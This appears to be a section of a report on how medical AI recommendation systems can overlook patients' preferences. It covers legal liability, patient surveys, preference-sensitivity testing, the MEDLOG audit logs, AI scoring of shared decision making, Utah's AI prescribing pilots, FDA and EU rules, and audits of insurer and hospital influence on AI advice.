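Doctors may also follow AI because departing from it seems legally risky. Suppose the woman declines apixaban and has a stroke a month later, and her family's lawyer discovers that the software recommended the drug. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have. A lawyer might use the software's advice as evidence, but the software does not set that standard. Few courts have dealt with AI advice, so doctors can only guess how much weight a court will give it.

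If an adult who is able to decide refuses a drug, the doctor may not give it to her, whatever the software recommends. The doctor must make sure she understands what she is refusing, as *Montgomery* requires in Britain. If she prefers another treatment that counts as reasonable under *McCulloch*, the doctor has good grounds for offering it, but no one has to provide an unreasonable one because it fits her values.

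A doctor is in a much weaker legal position if they depart from the software's advice because they assume the patient wouldn't want the treatment, but nobody has asked her. A doctor who follows the advice could also be liable, for example for prescribing apixaban without mentioning the bleeding risk or the alternatives.

When a patient's choice departs from the software's recommendation, a detailed note is the practical solution. "Patient declined anticoagulant" doesn't explain the decision. It would be better to record what the software recommended, what the doctor explained, and that the patient understood the risk of a stroke but had watched her father die of a bleed and chose two weeks of monitoring first. Conditional recommendations would also help. If the software had recommended waiting for patients who fear a bleed this much, the doctor's decision would agree with it.

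### What patients will accept

Most American patients are open to AI taking part in decisions if a doctor can overrule it. In the West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could change or override. Nine percent would want AI to decide without a doctor's review (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

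A separate survey of 1,007 clinicians found that 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. Doctors do seem to underestimate their patients' openness. The 20-point gap Thompson describes doesn't measure the size of that underestimate, because it subtracts the share of doctors who held this view from the 56% of patients who were comfortable. If all doctors had known the patient figure, and their own patients were typical, 100% of them should have answered yes.

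Patients were about as comfortable with AI deciding under a doctor's supervision as with a doctor deciding with AI's help. The figures were 53% and 52% for medical images, and 49% and 45% for prescriptions. With no doctor involved, they fell to 13% for images and 11% for prescriptions. The two arrangements that involve a doctor could still lead to different care, because a doctor who starts from the AI's decision may be more prone to automation bias than one who starts with the patient.

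Other surveys are less favourable to AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 47% of 3,488 adults were open to AI making a diagnosis if a human did a final review, 3% were open to AI doing it alone, and 41% were not open to it at all. About 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the answers don't show that opinion changed between June and November.

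In a Columbia University survey of 1,185 American adults, two thirds would rather wait up to 48 hours for a doctor or nurse to review an AI answer to a medical question than get it sooner without review, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria dos pacientes não segue orientações de saúde feitas por IA* (2026). People who said they had faced discrimination in medical settings were more willing to accept an AI answer. A doctor's review may reassure some of them less.

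A doctor's ability to override a recommendation protects a patient from a mistaken view of her values only if the doctor knows what she values. A doctor who checks the apixaban recommendation against the woman's records will probably approve it, because the reason to override it won't be in the records unless somebody has asked her what matters to her.

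## How can hospitals and regulators check that care fits what patients want?

Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation goes home on apixaban because the software recommended it and her doctor agreed, but she would have refused it if she had heard about the bleeding risk. A year later she has had neither a stroke nor a bleed. A hospital checking its software would count her case as a success, because the advice followed the evidence, the doctor accepted it, and she stayed well. Nothing in her records would show that she spent the year on a treatment she didn't want.

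Monitoring more patients in the same way would not reveal the mistake, because the missing information is what the patient would have chosen. Existing standards rarely help. Angus, Khera and colleagues report in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that most standards for using AI responsibly cover safety, such as catching invented facts, or compliance with procedures. Most don't address whether patients end up better off, which is a broader question than whether they got the care they wanted.

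### Testing a system before use

A hospital can start by varying only the patient's stated preference in a test case, as Basu did. The woman in the apixaban case dreads a stroke in one version and a bleed in another. The medical facts are identical, so a consistent difference in the advice must come from her preference.

Before the test, clinicians and patients should agree on which statements ought to change the advice, and in which direction. The test also needs some cases where the advice should stay the same whatever the patient prefers, such as antibiotics for meningitis. Otherwise, a system that gave in to every request would get a perfect score. A third version of each case should leave out the preference, to show whether the system asks about it, states an assumption or guesses without saying so.

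Hospitals could draw the cases from their own records. Basu began with 98,759 notes by community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators. Software flagged 69 in which preferences seemed to matter and produced 22 cases in five specialties, which physicians then checked for plausibility. The experiment used only two. But software that looks for signs of a preference will tend to miss patients like the woman on apixaban, whose notes don't include her preferences, so clinicians would need to add such cases themselves.

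Twenty-two cases would also be too few. A system that wrongly ignored the patient's preference in 5% of cases would still have about a one in three chance of passing all 22 (0.95<sup>22</sup> ≈ 0.32). With only four or five cases per specialty, it would have roughly an 80% chance of passing every case in a given specialty. A hospital needs about 60 cases per specialty to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. It should repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

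### Recording what the system assumed

Once a system is in use, the hospital needs to know which preferences the system's advice relied on. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MEDLOG, a standard record that software would create each time a medical AI model runs. It has nine fields: technical details of the event, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, the outcome, and any feedback.

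For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the log could show that her doctor entered her history, that the model recommended apixaban and that she took it. The log has no field for her preferences, so a fear of bleeding would appear only if the doctor had typed it among the inputs. If the doctor typed nothing about her preferences, a reviewer could not tell whether she had no strong view or nobody had asked her.

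A few extra entries would solve this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference behind the advice | A serious bleed is about as bad as a stroke |
| Source | Default assumption |
| What would reverse the advice | Thinking a bleed is more than twice as bad as a stroke |
| Confirmed with the patient | No |

A recorded preference could come from the patient's own words, an old note, a relative or a prediction. The entry should include a date, since a preference from before an operation may no longer hold.

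A hospital could use these entries to find a problem without knowing what any patient wanted. If 70 of 100 recommendations about blood thinners relied on a default assumption and doctors confirmed only 10 of those with the patient, 60 patients received advice based on an unchecked guess. Busy staff might tick "confirmed" without asking, so the hospital should also contact a sample of patients.

MEDLOG has already helped an intensive care unit in Bern find a different kind of hidden error while monitoring a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the model estimated a lower risk for those whose last laboratory test was over 22 hours old than for those tested within the past 2 hours, with estimates falling as the time since the test increased. The lack of recent information therefore made these patients look safer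 than they were. Advice based on a preference that nobody asked the patient about could mislead in a similar way. But none of the four MEDLOG pilots involved choosing a treatment. The other three covered the progression of tetanus, reports on the quality of sepsis care, and missed appointments.

### Measuring preference concordance

Preference concordance is the most direct measure of whether care fits the patient, but researchers calculate it in different ways. The Texas trials of knee replacement seem to have compared the treatment patients said they wanted with the one they received. By that method, a patient who asked for a treatment because of a false belief and then received it counts as a success.

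Sepucha's team predicted treatment from the patient's goals. This method can reveal a request that conflicts with those goals, but it depends on a good list of goals. The Cochrane standard, an informed choice that matches the patient's values, is the best of the three because it comes closest to the definition of preference misdiagnosis. It requires a knowledge test as well as questions about values.

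Hospitals should report concordance separately for patients who want a treatment and patients who don't, because even a good measure can produce a misleading average. Suppose two hospitals each see 100 women with atrial fibrillation, of whom 80 would choose apixaban if they were informed and 20 would refuse it. The first hospital gives it to all 100 without asking. The second asks everyone but makes mistakes: 15 of the 80 go without a drug they wanted, and 5 of the 20 take one they didn't. Both hospitals have a concordance of 80%, but the first overrode all 20 women who would have refused the drug, while the second overrode 5.

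This takes a fairly large survey. With 200 randomly chosen patients, the overall figure would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. But only about 40 would be women who would refuse the drug, and the figure for that group could easily be off by 13 points.

Hospitals should also ask patients about their goals before they see any recommendation, and ask again afterwards. If a chatbot persuades a man to have prostate surgery and the hospital only then asks what he wants, his answer will match his treatment whatever he wanted before. A change in his answers wouldn't prove undue influence, since he may have learned something, but it would be worth investigating if many patients' answers changed in the same direction.

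Decisional conflict and regret are easier to measure because patients only have to describe how they feel. High conflict is a useful sign that a patient needs more information or time. But misinformed patients can feel sure of their choice, and regret depends heavily on luck. A woman who declined apixaban for good reasons may regret it if she has a stroke. Both measures are worth collecting alongside concordance but can't replace it.

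### Can language models score the conversation?

Hospitals and regulators can also check whether the clinician asked about preferences at all. In OPTION12, trained observers score how far a clinician involves the patient in a decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the five items in OPTION-5, a shorter version, cover whether the clinician tries to find out the patient's preferences and whether those preferences become part of the decision. Human scoring is slow and expensive. Angus and colleagues note that AI tools for transcribing consultations are spreading quickly, so a language model that could score the transcripts would make routine checks much cheaper.

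In *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*, Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues tested AI scoring of shared decision making on 287 consultations between 12 surgeons and women with early breast cancer. Scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated at about 0.6 with the average of two human raters' scores. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.77 with each other, so the researchers describe the models as reaching 75% to 80% of human agreement.

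That comparison slightly favors the models, because averaging two people's scores cancels out some of their errors. A third human as reliable as the first two should have a correlation of about 0.82 with their average. The prompt also made a large difference. On the 40 consultations used to develop it, the correlation was 0.22 when GPT-4o was given only a definition of each item and scored one item at a time. Adding detailed descriptions and examples raised this to 0.45, and scoring all five items together raised it to 0.50.

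Rough scores may still be useful when consultations vary as much as these did. Human raters scored 30% of the consultations at 25 points or below and 35% at 75 or above. On average, the models distinguished high-scoring consultations from low-scoring ones.

Wit, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the practice of shared-decision making (OPTION12)*, tested five smaller models that hospitals can run on their own computers on Dutch melanoma consultations. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, and the researchers concluded that these models cannot yet replace people. The models repeatedly had trouble identifying who had said what. This is a serious problem when checking whether care fits what patients want, because "I'd have the operation" is a recommendation if the surgeon says it and a preference if the patient does.

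A harder test is to find the exact moments when a preference comes up. *Prompting is not enough* (Modenesi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 21 recorded consultations in which families and surgeons discussed spinal surgery for children with several long-term conditions. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the coders looked for | Two human coders | Qwen 2.5 32B | Small trained classifier |
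|---|---|---|---|
| Risks and drawbacks | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Patient's preferences and values | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Clinician's preferences and values | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 12 behaviours | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The language model was moderately good at finding talk of risks but barely better than chance at finding either side's preferences. Training a classifier on these consultations helped on average, but hardly at all for patients' preferences. The study covered only 19 patients and one fairly old model, which received no worked examples. The human figures also measure agreement between two coders, while the models' figures measure agreement with the two coders' combined labels. A current model might do much better, but a hospital would need to see separate results for preferences, because a good overall score can hide failure on the part the hospital cares about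 most.

*Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) compares its software's scores with OPTION12, which rates how well clinicians involve patients, and with patients' own answers about decisional conflict. Including patients' answers is sensible because even a perfect OPTION12 score shows only that the clinician involved the patient well, not that the treatment was right for her. A doctor who has treated someone for 20 years may also score badly for not asking about things the doctor already knows. For now, hospitals could use automated scores to choose which consultations a person should review, but not to judge individual doctors.

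### What a human reviewer can know

Many people see human review as the main safeguard for medical AI, and Utah is testing how far that review can be reduced. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), patients scan their faces and enter their medical history. The app scores the acne, then uses the score and the patient's health details to choose from eight medicines applied to the skin.

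Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians must approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* specifies that two independent physicians review each one. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions itself, and physicians review them all afterwards, once a week. After that, physicians review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with its reviewers at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", which are cases it must not handle, such as a pregnant patient.

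Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the 95% target as "concordance", but this means agreement between the app and a doctor. Of two patients with identical skin, one might put up with weeks of redness and peeling for the best chance of clear skin, while the other, who works with customers, might accept slower results to avoid them. If the app prescribes the same strong cream for both and the reviewers approve, agreement is 100%, even though the second patient would not have chosen that treatment.

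A reviewer who never meets the patient can judge from the file whether a drug is safe and suits that type of acne, but can learn about the patient's preferences only if the app asked and recorded the answer. A second reviewer reading the same file would learn nothing more about those preferences. Reviewers may also be prone to automation bias if they see the app's choice before forming their own view.

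Utah tracks complaints and how often the app passes cases to a person, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time without giving a reason. These channels could reveal an unwanted treatment, but mainly when the patient knows there was an alternative. Nolla could ask a random sample of patients a month later whether they knew about other treatments and whether they would choose the same one again.

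The gap does limited harm with acne creams, because someone who dislikes the peeling can stop using them. The state's policy is to be less willing to test AI where harm is greater or harder to undo. The same stages would protect patients poorly in a choice between surgery and medication, because a weekly review could come after the operation.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, has a similar limitation. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the company graded disagreements between the AI and clinicians by medical risk, and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Renewing a safe drug that the patient no longer wanted would presumably count as no risk on that scale. The office also did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

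### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four criteria that decision support must meet to fall outside this regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional rather than direct them. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

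According to National Law Review, that last criterion involves a plain-language account of the software's inputs, methods, data sources, testing and limitations, along with the relevant facts about the patient. A developer could list an assumed preference among the inputs, but none of the four criteria requires this, or any evidence that the advice changes appropriately when the patient's preferences change.

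The guidance comes closest to the issue where it covers software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that critics thought the 2022 version imposed unnecessary conditions. Under the revised version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that told a doctor only "Start apixaban" would therefore seem to fall outside this exception, since going home without the drug is also reasonable.

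One of the FDA's examples makes the rule less clear. It describes software that recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on "patient preferences", and treats the case as having only one appropriate option. If preferences help decide the plan, other plans must be reasonable for patients with different preferences. The example makes sense only if just one option is appropriate once the patient's preferences are known. The guidance does not explain how the software should obtain those preferences or what it should do without them.

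The exemption applies only to software for health professionals, so it does not cover chatbots that advise patients directly. But according to Angus and colleagues, companies can often label such products as low-risk wellness tools and may then avoid FDA requirements.

Federal certification rules for electronic health records rely instead on transparency. A 2024 rule (HTI-1) required developers to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including its purpose, who funded its development and how it was tested. The list did not include how the tool handles patients' preferences. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

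Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the systems. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not require anyone to find out what the patient wants, so a doctor could do everything it describes and still approve apixaban for a woman who would refuse the drug.

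The American and European rules may help a clinician notice and correct bad advice, but none specifically requires evidence that care matches patients' preferences. Regulators could start by asking developers of systems that recommend treatment for the results of tests in which only the patient's preferences change. These tests would be much quicker than a trial, although they would not show what happens when doctors use the system.

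### When an insurer or hospital sets the priorities

All these checks are less reliable if the organisation that runs them benefits from a particular result. In the back pain example, the insurer's software and the hospital's software gave opposite advice. Neither recommendation was medically wrong, but each was profitable for the organisation that owned the software.

Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue* describes how the large American insurer Elevance Health uses AI to automate part of prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Elevance's data chief says people still review denials and that the company continuously audits the AI's decisions. He also says it applies an "affordability lens" to balance cost and quality.

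Reviewing denials protects patients, but only those whose doctors have already requested the treatment. If software steers a doctor towards the cheaper option at the start, the insurer never receives a request to deny. Review also doesn't help a patient whose insurer approves an operation she doesn't want. Angus and colleagues found no studies of whether insurers' AI tools have changed how often they refuse treatment.

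Hospitals may soon have new incentives too. In July 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, proposed a separate payment category for software-based services, and 21 billing codes would move to it in 2027. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that paying for each use could increase use and spending without a clear link to better outcomes, because each extra use costs very little to provide.

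An AI system can consider cost without having a conflict of interest. Some patients care a lot about what they will pay, and a public health service has to share a limited budget fairly. One speaker quoted by Healthcare Innovation points out that a recommendation is of little use if the patient can't get the treatment. The system should show whose costs it is considering, so that the doctor can tell a patient's worry about her bills from an insurer's wish to spend less.

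An auditor could test whether an institution's instructions influence the AI's advice by running the same cases with and without them. If adding the instructions shifts the advice towards cheaper or more profitable care while the patients' stated preferences stay the same, the instructions are responsible. MEDLOG would make this test easier, because its input field should include the instructions given to a language model as well as the patient's details. Auditors could also check what kind of care patients received when it didn't fit their preferences. If most of these patients had a procedure they would have declined, and the hospital earns money from that procedure, the hospital should investigate. Doctors may have favoured the procedure before the hospital adopted the software, so the auditor would need to compare the results with those from earlier patients or another hospital.

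The auditor should not work for the organisation that chose the instructions. In its pilots, Utah already has independent technical firms and academic health organisations review de-identified records of AI decisions and test the safeguards. They could also check these records for financial influence, if the records include the institution's instructions and what each patient said they wanted.
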